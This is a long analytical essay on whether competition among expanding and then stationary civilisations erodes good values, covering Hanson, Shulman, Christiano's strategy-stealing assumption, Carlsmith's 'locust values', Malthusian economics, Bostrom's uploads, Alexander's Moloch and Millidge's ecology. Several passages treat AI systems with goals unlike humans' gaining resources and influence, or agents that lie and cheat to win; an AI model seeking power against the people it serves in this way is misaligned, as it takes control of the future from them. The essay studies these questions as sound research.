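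The argument depends on the race being finite. If unclaimed stars went on forever, any difference in speed would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the faster civilisation would have surrounded the slower one and taken nearly everything else, though the slower one might keep a sphere billions of light years across. The expansion of space prevents this by putting distant galaxies out of reach. If dark energy is fading, that limit could disappear, but a handicap of a trillionth would still take a very long time to matter. The Locusts would have to travel ten trillion light years to gain ten, and ten trillion is about 600 times the greatest distance that light leaving today can cover if dark energy is constant.

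Shulman also considered burning resources for speed. The Locusts might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. They might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that briefly made them a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would copy the most productive of these projects early on, because a star burned then might win them many more. As the universe filled up, each burned star would win fewer new ones, so the Eudaimonians could stop well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached.

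Hanson replied in a comment that this would work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the initial frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use its oases for other purposes only once they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He warned that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. This is a good answer if the instructions last, which depends on copying them without error for billions of years.

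Another reader doubted that anyone would pay for the instructions, since a sponsor would gain nothing from a happy galaxy billions of light years away and a plain replicator would be simpler to build. Shulman thought the economics might instead favour probes with other purposes, because the first launches would take an enormous mobilisation and few people would rally behind a project to create Locusts. These probes could also give their funders benefits such as scientific information or protection against rival civilisations. Within our galaxy, they might even send matter home over many millions of years.

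The reader also asked whether the settlers could keep what they had won. Shulman granted that the need for defence might spoil very long-term plans, such as using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years. But settlers could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone else took them.

### Copying the winner

The Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts by copying their strategy and changing only how they use what they gain. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the general form of this idea. He considered a world in which people share power with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that is useful for many different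 goals.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some games, the player who moves first can copy any winning plan the second player might have, which proves that the second player has none.

If the assumption is true, an agent's values do not affect its success, and each agent's share of the future stays close to its starting share. Suppose that people control 99 per cent of resources and an AI with other goals controls 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. Together the groups would expect to end up with 99 per cent. In such a frontier race, selection might still eliminate slow strategies, but it would not favour one set of ultimate aims over another.

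Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised several objections in the comments. He argued that people might fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, in which case an AI that deferred to their judgement would fall behind one that did not. Christiano answered that people need not understand the strategy. They could tell their own AI to gather influence useful for many purposes and keep them in control of it, and they could rely on the AI's judgement about which resources to acquire.

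Dai also worried about people who care more about the present than about the distant future. Christiano had argued that AIs with longer horizons might gain a one-time advantage over them, without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that this advantage could still cost people much of the value of the universe. Christiano shared some of this concern, and added that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time. These objections apply to Shulman's plan, which works only for settlers who see that they should postpone their rewards until the race is over.

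### Regrettable waste and built-in disadvantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption in a 2025 talk about whether good values can survive competition. He thinks people often confuse two problems. The first is what he calls negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative, as when two countries each build a large arsenal because the other has one. The second is that competition may favor some values over others, even if nobody does anything they would all regret.

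A simple contest, like those economists use to study lobbying, shows the difference. Two owners each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total resources spent on the contest. If both want resources for later use, each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it has. They split the new galaxy evenly, and each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it evenly without a contest, each would have had a whole galaxy.

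Both owners would like such an agreement, whatever they plan to do with their galaxies. Carlsmith uses the example of someone who wants to create happiness and an AI that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. They disagree about what a galaxy should be used for, but neither wants to see it burned as fuel. The difficulty is for each to make promises that the other can trust, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make that easier.

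If one owner instead has what Carlsmith calls locust values, favouring expansion and consumption for their own sake, it spends its entire half-galaxy on the contest. The other owner's best reply is to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. The locust takes the remaining 71 per cent and can burn that too. It would not want an agreement to save fuel, because it wants to burn fuel.

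In this contest, using more resources always wins more territory. Shulman replies to the Locusts that in space this soon stops being true, because a probe can travel at almost the maximum speed without using much of a galaxy. Carlsmith gives the example of a locust that burns a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. If that is possible, and the gain recurs at every galaxy along the way, the patient civilisation loses. He considers this a question about the physics of space travel, on which he is not an expert, and notes that some people he knows are very optimistic. Shulman's point about speed gives some support to the optimists, though not where the number of probes decides the outcome.

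Locust values are Carlsmith's clearest case of a built-in advantage, but he lists several others:

- Some agents refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and others will do whatever works.
- The most effective strategy might itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which would be a cost to some agents and not to others. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about all the political strategies that are possible.
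- Some agents have something fragile to protect, such as biological human beings, while their rivals do not.
- An agent that doesn't mind if its successors have different values can save the cost of preventing such changes.
- Some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt.
- Less cautious agents may act sooner. They might gain an advantage even if they would have thought their actions mistakes had they stopped to reflect.

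Acting sooner is particularly advantageous in a frontier race. By Ord's figures, a lone civilisation would lose very little by thinking for a million years before it set out, but one with an impatient neighbour might lose most of the galaxies within reach to that neighbour.

A questioner pointed out that some of these differences could favour either side, since agents with bad values may also have rules they won't break or things to protect. Carlsmith agreed that the list was a little unfair, because he could pick whichever rival would do best against good values. The assumption almost certainly fails against some conceivable rival, but it only has to hold against rivals that actually exist, and perhaps nobody will create an agent with locust values.

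This only partly reassures Carlsmith, because he thinks selection could produce such agents gradually. Nearly everyone wants power and resources as a means to something else. Agents that come to value them for their own sake may do slightly better, and their successors may value them even more. This would take many rounds of selection, so the danger is greater in a long race than in a short one.

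He also thinks there may be no single scale of competitiveness. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A race then need not lead to one winning type, and the outcome may depend on who meets whom.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least from agents with locust values. He finds the necessary controls frightening in their own right. Controls that depended on a government over everyone would also contradict the assumption that many owners remain independent.

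### From the race to the period after it

Shulman's argument sets a limit on how much selection can occur during expansion. If extra fuel soon stops buying useful speed, and instructions for later cost almost nothing to carry, settlers with a wide range of aims can finish the race with about the share they would have won as Locusts. The argument says nothing about civilisations that never joined the race, joined late or refused to use the winning strategy. It also doesn't establish that competition will ease after expansion ends. That requires further premises:

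- The race leaves nothing worth having for later arrivals. Hanson's fast colonists leave most slow-burning resources behind, so slower waves might continue the race after the first has passed.
- Settlers who planned to expand first and spend later actually make the change. Their probes have to recognise that the race is over, although some of them will be billions of light years from anyone who could tell them.
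- Holding a star system costs much less than seizing one. Hanson assumes this, but when the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Shulman in 2023 whether stars could be defended well enough to deter attack, he said he did not know.
- Owners and their successors keep the values they started with, and nobody with locust values appears later, from inside or outside.
- Owners do not lose their holdings peacefully either. If they sell them, divide them or copy more successful neighbours, some types can still replace others.
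- Crowding in one place does not spread. In the same interview, Shulman described owners with separate resources, some of whom have many descendants and others few, living side by side. But if everyone shared the income from all resources equally, those who copied themselves most could reduce it to subsistence for all.

While civilisations are still expanding, the distance to the last reachable galaxy limits how far a slightly slower one can fall behind. Once expansion is over, a small disadvantage in holding or increasing resources could keep adding up for as long as the owners remained in contact. In the *Robin Hanson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hanson describes a few billion years of expansion, followed by about 100 billion years in which civilisations that have met can communicate. If one owner's holdings shrank relative to a rival's by one part in 100 billion each year, they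 would fall by about 3 per cent over three billion years of expansion, then by 63 per cent of what remained over the next 100 billion years.

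## The case that fixed resources bring back life at subsistence

Even if an owner keeps all its stars, the people or minds living on its resources can end up poor if they keep multiplying. Hanson expects the crowding that Malthus described to return once growth ends, and Bostrom and Assadi think it might.

### Births, deaths and income

The economic historian Gregory Clark builds the Malthusian model from three assumptions in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*. The first two are that the birth rate is higher and the death rate is lower when people have more to live on. The third is that each person has less to live on when there are more people, because land is scarce. One farmer with fifty acres can let cattle roam over them. With a second worker the farm can keep milk cows, and with more it can grow grain and then vegetables. Each extra worker adds to output, but less than the one before,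 so output per worker falls.

Subsistence is the income at which births equal deaths. Population grows when income is above this level, which pushes income down, and shrinks when income is below it, which lets income recover. Better technology makes people richer for a while, but births then exceed deaths until the larger population has used up the gain. In the long run, technology affects how many people there are, and the birth and death rates at each income level determine how well they live.

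In this model, war, disease and poor sanitation raise living standards because they raise the death rate at any given income, and better medicine lowers living standards. People at subsistence also need not be hungry. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition its people were at subsistence on both dates. Two pounds of wheat a day would have kept a labourer fit for work, but the daily wage of the poorest labourers bought about eighteen pounds in 1400 and nine in 1650.

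*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) puts the model into equations. Each worker's income is y = (AX/L)^α, where A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly crowding reduces income. Each worker spends a share γ of this income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ. (For simplicity, each child has one parent.) A worker therefore raises γy/ρ children, and population is steady when this equals 1. Income is then ρ/γ, which doesn't depend on technology or land. The steady population is (γ/ρ)^(1/α) × AX, so it doubles if technology or land doubles.

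Suppose that a child costs 2 units, people spend a fifth of their income on children, and α is ½. Income settles at 10 units. If A doubles, income jumps to about 14, and each worker raises 1.4 children. Three generations later, the population has grown by 83 per cent and income has fallen back to 10.4. Eventually there are twice as many people as at the start, each with an income of 10 units.

Ashraf and Galor assume that everyone is alike. If a few people instead spent a quarter of their income on children, and their children did the same, each of them would raise 1.25 children at an income of 10, while everyone else would raise one. They would multiply until income fell to 8, where the others would raise only 0.8 children each and gradually disappear. Here selection makes crowding worse, because it favours those who keep multiplying at an income too low for others to replace themselves.

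### The evidence from before 1800

World population rose from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800. Women can bear twelve or more children, but Clark calculates that an average of only 2.005 per woman survived to adulthood over this period. These figures alone don't establish that poverty kept growth so slow, because disease or violence could have had the same effect at any income.

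Ashraf and Galor tested a more specific prediction, that places with better technology or land had more people but not richer ones. Comparing technology and population directly could mislead, because dense populations may also invent more. They therefore used when each country's inhabitants took up farming as a stand-in for technology, since earlier farming tended to lead to more advanced technology later. As a further check, they predicted this date from the number of wild plant and animal species native to each region that people could domesticate.

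Ashraf and Galor found that, across 147 countries, 1 per cent more time since the start of farming was associated with 1.09 per cent higher population density in 1500, after allowing for land quality, latitude, continent and access to water. Land that was 1 per cent more productive was associated with 0.58 per cent higher density. When they used the wild species suitable for domestication to predict the start of farming, in a smaller set of 96 countries, the estimate for time since farming began rose to 2.08 per cent. Neither an earlier start to farming, their proxy for technology, nor more productive land had a statistically significant effect on income per head, and the estimated effects on income were about a tenth of those on density. They found the same pattern for the years 1 and 1000.

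The data are too weak to justify the precision of these estimates. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted they had no basis for calculating north-west Africa's population before the nineteenth century. They sometimes guessed a country's population from the density they thought its economy could support, so part of the link between technology and density may reflect their own assumptions. Where the atlas has only a regional total, Ashraf and Galor gave every country in the region the same density. They did this for about three-quarters of their countries in the Americas, so they have far fewer than 147 independent observations.

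The income figures, from the economist Angus Maddison, cover fewer countries still. With so few, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance, but the estimates are also small, which gives the Malthusian reading some support. Ashraf and Galor also considered whether Maddison had assumed Malthusian stagnation when compiling the figures. He indicated that he had not, and their results held up under alternative tests designed to address this.

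Economists still teach this account of the past. In *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course in economic history, DeLong (2026) writes that from 5000 BC to 1500, better technology led to more people but not to better lives.

### Whether the long run ever arrives

The historian Bret Devereaux accepts Malthus's logic but rejects his premises in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*. Malthus wrote at the start of a burst of growth that each society goes through only once, when death rates have begun to fall but birth rates have not. Earlier farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique could arrive before they reached their limit. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which suggests to Devereaux that new techniques often raised the limit in time. He agrees that crowding had some effect,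 since wages tended to fall before great plagues and often rose afterwards.

Devereaux also argues that some comforts can last even when food per person does not improve. If better farming lets the same land feed more people, some of them can make pots and roof tiles or build aqueducts. People in two societies might each eat 3,000 calories a day, but one society has tiled houses and clean running water while the other has mud huts and a well. The simple model does not account for this difference. In that model, population growth cancels out a gain in income only because income affects births and deaths, so comforts that affect neither could last.

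The point about time matters a great deal for the history of Rome or medieval England, but it gives little reason to expect that a mature steady state would avoid subsistence, since no new techniques would arrive to raise the limit. At the average growth rate implied by Clark's figures, less than 0.01 per cent a year, a population would grow tenfold in about 34,000 years. That is far longer than any state has lasted but very short compared with the trillions of years for which the smallest stars burn.

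The point about comforts is stronger, but it depends on what else people could do with the same resources. A Roman potter's clay could not have fed a child, but if minds run on computers, the energy that powers a luxury could power another mind instead. Lineages that used it that way would become more numerous.

### Hanson's dream time

People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, which is the obvious objection to Malthus today. Devereaux expects world population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century and living standards to keep rising. Hanson answers that the present is a brief "dream time", unlike almost all of the past and probably almost all of the future.

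In Hanson's account, the population of foragers doubled about every quarter of a million years and that of farmers about every thousand years. The industrial economy has grown much faster, and population has not kept up, so incomes have risen far above subsistence. This wealth lets people act on false beliefs, or on values that don't increase their number of descendants, and still live long and happy lives. Low fertility is Hanson's clearest example. Behaviour that leaves fewer descendants in the long run tends to disappear, and some groups with large families, such as the Hutterites, a Christian community in North America, already grow much faster than the societies around them.

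Since physical limits must end exponential growth, Hanson expects our distant descendants to resemble our distant ancestors. They would live in many separate cultures, innovate little and behave in ways well suited to their surroundings. Their incomes would be near subsistence, as they have been for nearly all animals, nearly all humans until 200 years ago and about a billion people today. Hanson doesn't think such lives must be miserable, and rejects descriptions of foragers' and farmers' lives as hell. But fifteen years later, he thought he had given too little attention to how painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be.

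The argument requires parents to pass the habit of having large families to their children. If a sect's couples raise four children each and half of them leave for the wider society, the sect stays the same size. But sects differ in how many children they keep, and those that keep more will grow. Children who leave may also have inherited some desire for a large family. Hanson needs some lineages to keep growing and nobody to stop them, but he does not need people in every rich society to want more children.

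### How one growing lineage could crowd out the rest

Suppose 100 agents share 1,000 units of income a year and each needs 1 unit a year to survive. Each starts with 10 units, and the income can support 1,000 agents. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, it reaches subsistence when 100 × 1.01^t = 1,000, which takes about 231 years.

If 99 of the lineages keep their numbers constant and only one grows, the population reaches subsistence when 99 + 1.01^t = 1,000, after about 684 years. That is only about three times as long as if all 100 had grown, and by then nine-tenths of the agents belong to the growing lineage. If that lineage grew by only 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 6,800 years.

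The calculation implicitly assumes that each newcomer gets an equal share of the 1,000 units. If each lineage instead keeps the 10 units it owns, the growing lineage reaches subsistence after 231 years, when it has ten members, and everyone else still has 10 units. Bryan Caplan makes the related point that population growth need not impoverish people who own things.

But separate ownership does not guarantee that most people are comfortable. Suppose ten of the hundred lineages grow until their holdings can support no more members. Those ten then have 100 people living on 1 unit each, while the other 90 people still have 10 units each. Most people, 100 out of 190, live at subsistence, even though nine-tenths of all income goes to those who limited their numbers.

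### What competition might remove

Crowding could happen much faster among minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers "uploads", human minds that run on computers. A copy needs no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that quickly for long, so incomes would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often. Any government that guaranteed each upload an income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

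Competition might then change the minds themselves. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads learn to separate their abilities into modules and hire parts of one another. One upload buys arithmetic from a specialist firm, another buys language, and a third buys a module that decides how to manage its life. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. If no surviving combination of modules is conscious, the result is a rich and technically advanced society with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

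In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no leisure. People evolved to enjoy friendship, games, art and love because these once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In the future, the most successful way to live might be constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Play and art might instead survive as signals. A peacock's tail is useful to the peacock because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and a display that uses a lot of resources might do the same for an upload. Bostrom is sceptical, partly because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads may not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could also guarantee its quality using fewer resources. And such displays aren't always worth having. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed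 by destroying large amounts of wealth in public.

Bostrom questions the confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so until now, but he does not predict either scenario. He also separates two ways "eudaemonic" agents, his term for those who keep consciousness and leisure, could lose. Rivals could take everything these agents have and drive them out of existence. Or the agents could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of population and wealth steadily declines.

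The second outcome depends partly on growth. While unclaimed resources remain, a eudaemonic owner's share of total wealth can shrink even if it loses nothing, because others can claim more. Once total wealth is fixed, its share can shrink only if it loses some of what it has. Its share of the population could still fall towards zero if its neighbours filled their own territories with copies, but it would have as much as before to spend on a good life.

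Bostrom gives other reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could spend their resources on the life they wanted. More productive agents might rob them, or persuade governments to favour efficiency over leisure. Their descendants might come to care more about output. And if everybody wants eudaemonic life to continue but hopes that someone else will support it, too little of it may survive. However, a long conflict need not end with their extinction. If advanced agents could permanently commit themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning one and be safe afterwards.

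He nevertheless concludes that only a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could tax efficient but joyless ways of working, subsidise those that support flourishing, and ban the most dangerous types of agent. A local power that did this would reduce its own productivity and fall behind those that did not.

### Assadi's two arguments and three exits

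Assadi writes about more than poverty. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is good. Today countries seem to have considerable freedom to adopt practices that put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might give them more energy. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last.

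If a fixed amount of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then reduce it to subsistence. People struggling to survive would have little to spare for anything else they valued. The limit on resources implies that income per person will stop rising, but not that it will fall, since it could stay high forever if the population also stopped growing. Assadi says only that population growth "might" reduce income, and the case for expecting this comes from Hanson's claim that fast-growing lineages will eventually predominate.

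The other reason is that successful institutions might finish spreading once technology stood still, as a gene does in what biologists call a selective sweep. No later revolution would then overturn the result. Assadi illustrates the effect of rapid change with the saying that generals always fight the last war, which would be no fault if the next war were like it. Efficient institutions could spread even if every owner were rich, provided that those who adopted them gained at the expense of those who didn't.

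Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government could restrain competition, but it would have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would leave most of the future to competing successors.
- Independent powers could coordinate. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences, divided the sea into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They watched each other and needed no outside authority to enforce the rules.
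- Defence could be so much easier than attack that local authorities could ignore competitive pressure from outside.

The last condition conflicts with Bostrom's view that a local power cannot control evolution for long. His argument is strong while there is unclaimed territory, or while a productive power can conquer an unproductive one. If there is nothing left to claim and conquest brings no net gain, it is much less clear how one power's greater productivity would harm its neighbour.

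Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail, so the probability that they all fail is a lower limit on the probability of such a future. Suppose somebody gives a world government a 50 per cent chance, coordination 50 per cent if there is no world government, and defensive advantage 50 per cent if there is neither. The chance that all three fail is then 12.5 per cent. Raising each figure to about 80 per cent would bring it below 1 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the assumption of inevitability. If birth rates stayed low without any of the three conditions, for instance, subsistence might never return.

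### Which premise to deny

Wei Dai listed other ways to escape subsistence in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson's posts on the subject. Each scenario challenges a different part of the argument. Dai's broader concern was that the far future is hard to predict, and that people who think an outcome is inevitable may have overlooked an alternative.

| Scenario | What keeps incomes high | Premise it denies |
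|---|---|---|
| World government | One power limits population everywhere | Nobody can stop a growing lineage |
| Strong security | Nations, tribes or families limit their own numbers and keep others out | Growing groups can take a share of everyone's resources |
| Non-human capital | Nations with too many people and too few machines lose power | Greater numbers bring a competitive advantage |
| Unlimited growth | New physics, or new kinds of value, let the economy grow forever | Total income has a limit |
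| Selfish memes | Ideas that spread by imitation draw people's resources away from raising children | People turn spare income into descendants |
| Disease, war and disasters | Repeated losses keep population down | Population has time to grow until people are poor |

Hanson replied that strong security might keep incomes high in the nations that limited their populations, but not for the typical person in the world. His prediction is mostly about median income. In the example where ten of a hundred lineages fill their holdings, the median person is at subsistence, but average income is above 5 units. Dai asked why the median should matter more than the average, and Hanson said that theory makes clearer predictions about the median. Both could be right, since most minds could be poor while most resources belonged to owners who were not.

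Dai also thought that strong security could help if something else led most nations to limit their numbers. Those nations could then prosper even if a few others refused, whereas without strong security every nation would have to agree.

In reply to the argument about capital, Dai was told only to learn more about the economics of growth, but developed the argument anyway. If military strength in the far future depends on having many machines per person, a nation that let its population grow too large would become weak. In peacetime the same machines could produce plenty of consumer goods. This outcome requires competition to punish nations for having too many people but not for luxury. But a nation that used its machines to build weapons in peacetime might defeat one that used them to make televisions.

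Unlimited growth conflicts with Hanson's calculations about atoms and value, which he defended as the best estimate that present physics allows. One reader suggested sending surplus people into newly created universes. Hanson answered that the inhabitants of each universe could still live at subsistence. Another reader pointed out that if creating and settling a universe took few enough resources, the supply might grow faster than any population. Hanson agreed that this would follow if each new person could make a universe, but he thought that was a much stronger assumption than that new universes are possible.

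Unlike the other scenarios, disasters fit the Malthusian model well. In Clark's version, anything that raises the death rate at a given income also raises the income at which births and deaths balance. Regular plagues could therefore keep the survivors well above hunger indefinitely. But they would be better off because so many others had died, which is not what most people mean by escaping Malthus.

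In the scenario about memes, ideas that persuade people to spend their time spreading ideas instead of raising children could hold population down. Hanson objected that having children may be a good way to spread ideas. Another reader added that ideas that encourage large families also have an advantage when parents teach them to their children. Dai expected people to evolve some resistance to the anti-child ideas, but suggested that new ones might keep overcoming it.

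Nick Szabo made a similar suggestion in his post on cosmic Malthusian limits. Hanson expects genes to adapt to contraception and the other modern conditions that reduce fertility, but if culture changes faster than genes, it could keep finding new ways to reduce fertility before genes caught up. Szabo therefore rejected the premise that an inherited desire for children must eventually win, though he noted two answers to his argument. Ideas also compete for limited resources, so they may face Malthusian limits of their own. And minds on computers might reproduce very quickly and evolve as fast as culture, in which case culture would lose its advantage in speed.

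## The case that lasting competition preserves variety and cooperation

Bostrom's uploads lose their leisure, and perhaps their consciousness, because rivals without them do better. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander turned this fear into something like a general law in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He imagines a few rats landing on an island full of food. They live at ease and make great art until, a few generations later, their population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation than in other sects, so it gradually replaces them, and any sect that tries to bring art back dies out.

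Alexander thinks this happens wherever agents compete hard for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they care about. Those who make the sacrifice win, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made it, nobody has an advantage, but what they gave up is gone. He grants that spare resources, physical limits (starving slaves work badly), coordination, and the need to please customers and voters hold the process back for now. But he expects technology to erode most of these protections, and he doubts that coordination could make up for their loss. His remedy is a single benevolent power over the whole universe, so it doesn't help where there are many independent owners.

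Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if agents are only 95 per cent selfish. That may be true of people today, but selection would also act on the unselfish 5 per cent.

### Crowded seas

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that wild organisms already live at the limit of their resources, so if Alexander were right, one supreme organism should have replaced all the others, but none has. The sunlit ocean holds more than 150,000 species of plankton with complex cells, according to *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, even though variety should be hardest to sustain there because the ocean is much the same from place to place.

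Ecologists find this puzzling too, because their simplest theory agrees with Alexander. Suppose several species depend on one scarce nutrient. Species A can maintain its numbers when the water contains 2 units per litre, and species B needs 3. A keeps growing until only 2 units are left, and B dies out. As *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms under different temperatures* explains, the species that can survive on the least should be the only one left. With more resources, more species can survive, but in a steady state there are never more species than resources.

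Millidge gives four reasons why real competition rarely ends this way:

- Returns diminish. A cell that gets better and better at catching light gains less from each improvement, because it runs short of something else.
- Energy budgets are finite. Whatever an organism spends on speed it cannot spend on armour, so none can be best at everything.
- Species create niches for other species. A new plant is food for some animals and shelter for others.
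- Success can depend on how common a type is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. When one type spreads, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks.

Under negative frequency dependence, each individual does worse as its type becomes more common. Christie and McNickle (2023), in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, argue that this is central to maintaining diversity, because it lets rare types increase and stops common ones from excluding the rest.

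Suppose an island's lake yields 600 rations of fish a year and its fields yield 400 rations of grain, however many people work them. Each person needs one ration, and children take up their parents' trade. With 100 fishers and 900 farmers, each fisher gets six rations and each farmer gets less than half of one, so the number of fishers grows and the number of farmers falls. With 900 fishers and 100 farmers, each farmer gets four rations and each fisher gets two-thirds of one, so the reverse happens. In both cases the island ends up with 600 fishers and 400 farmers, all living at subsistence, and neither trade displaces the other.

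This outcome depends on a trade-off between the two jobs. Someone who divides the day between them, and is 90 per cent as good as a specialist at each, would get 0.9 of a ration and leave too few children. If someone could do both jobs full-time with no drawback, they would get two rations, and their descendants would replace everybody else.

Being rare can also help without any trade-off. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* notes that predators that have learned to look for common prey may overlook an unusual one. Millidge compares selection that favors rare types to politics, where weaker powers band together against whoever is about to take over.

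### How good the biological evidence is

Biologists have measured the advantage of being rare. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, bacteria that made their own amino acids and bacteria that could not were each able to invade when outnumbered 100 to 1 by the other. Minter, Watts and colleagues (2015), in *Negative frequency-dependent selection is intensified at higher population densities in protist populations*, had pairs of strains of one plankton species compete. The strains did not all respond alike, but overall the advantage of being rare was greater when the water was more crowded. This result supports Millidge's argument because it suggests that crowding can protect variety, though it comes from a single species.

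A mathematical model in *The paradox of enrichment in phytoplankton by induced competitive interactions* also suggests that several species can coexist when nutrients are scarce, but that one crowds out the rest in competition for space when nutrients are very abundant. Nobody had tested this mechanism in real water when the paper appeared.

But plankton may be a poor example. In *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox*, Behrenfeld, O'Malley and colleagues (2021) consider the distances between the small zones where individual drifting algae use up the nutrients, and conclude that the algae may hardly compete for nutrients. Chance alone would then produce an astronomical number of species, and the puzzle would be why there are so few. If the researchers are right, the sea is full of variety because competition there is weak, which is closer to Alexander's view than to Millidge's.

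The variety that a crowded world can hold is also limited. *A resource-based game theoretical approach for the paradox of the plankton* describes the standard model of two competitors, in which both survive if each limits the growth of its own kind more than the growth of the other. The island meets this condition, since an extra fisher takes fish from other fishers and nothing from farmers. But stable coexistence gets harder as the number of species grows.

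Still, the example of the lake and the fields shows that more than one type can survive on fixed resources. It gives less reason to expect Alexander's artistic rats to survive. The island keeps both fishers and farmers because each group has a separate source of food, but it will have no full-time painters unless painting provides someone with food.

### Whether competition made people kind

Millidge argues that competition produced much of what people value, including curiosity and play, which are related to art. Both lead animals to explore and find things their rivals miss. Affection and friendship help because friends rescue each other. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who grows powerful enough to ignore everyone else. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight among themselves. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty,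 honour and justice, and taught those ideas to their children. He regards liberalism as a later invention of the same sort, which lets people who disagree work together.

If this is right, Alexander may have drawn the wrong conclusion from his example of the rats. Humans evolved a capacity for love during a long struggle at the edge of subsistence, so such a struggle does not necessarily destroy everything of value. Other animals also show affection and play, and cooperation has evolved many times, so Millidge thinks a society of competing AIs might develop something similar.

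Millidge is also unusually sceptical of slack, the spare resources that Alexander and Hanson both say allow art and philosophy to flourish. He says that slack mostly produces drift. In his view, most changes to a well-adapted design make it worse, and random changes are unlikely to produce anything people would admire. In a January 2026 post, he applies similar reasoning to AIs that start out caring about people. Even if their opinions changed at random, he argues, nearly every change would lead them away from that starting point.

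This argument is persuasive about inherited traits that selection has stopped maintaining, like the eyes of cave fish. It is less persuasive about deliberate choices, such as a rich owner's decision to pay for an orchestra, because these don't arise through drift. The two accounts may be compatible, with competition explaining why anyone wants music and slack explaining how they can afford it. In a discussion of the talk, one reader objected that neither slack nor competition reliably produces goodness, because nothing in nature does. Millidge mostly agreed, and claimed only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution.

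### Would cooperation outlast growth?

Cooperation does not evolve everywhere, and Millidge lists the conditions it needs. The end of growth would affect them differently.

One condition is that owners have roughly equal power. A coalition can restrain an owner that is stronger than any single rival, but not one that is stronger than all its rivals together. Fixed resources don't make owners equal, and they may preserve whatever inequality existed when expansion ended, because a weak owner can no longer catch up by claiming empty stars.

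Another is that both sides can gain from dealing with each other. This would still be true on the island, where the amount of food is fixed but fishers and farmers who like a mixed diet can swap fish for grain. It depends more on what the owners want. In Millidge's example, an AI that cares only about paper clips and one that cares only about staplers would have much less to trade than two people with many interests.

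To sustain cooperation, agents also need to meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Suppose two owners gain 3 units each when both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat, while a lone cheat gains 5 and its victim nothing. If a victim never cooperates again, a cheat gains more overall than a cooperator only when the chance of another meeting is below 50 per cent. Long-lived neighbours with nowhere else to go would easily exceed that chance. Owners in separate groups of galaxies might not, because they could exchange only hundreds of messages before the expansion of space cut them off. A cheat has nothing to lose in the last exchange, and if both sides know when it will come, they have less reason to cooperate in earlier exchanges too. Distance also makes it harder to communicate, which is another condition for cooperation.

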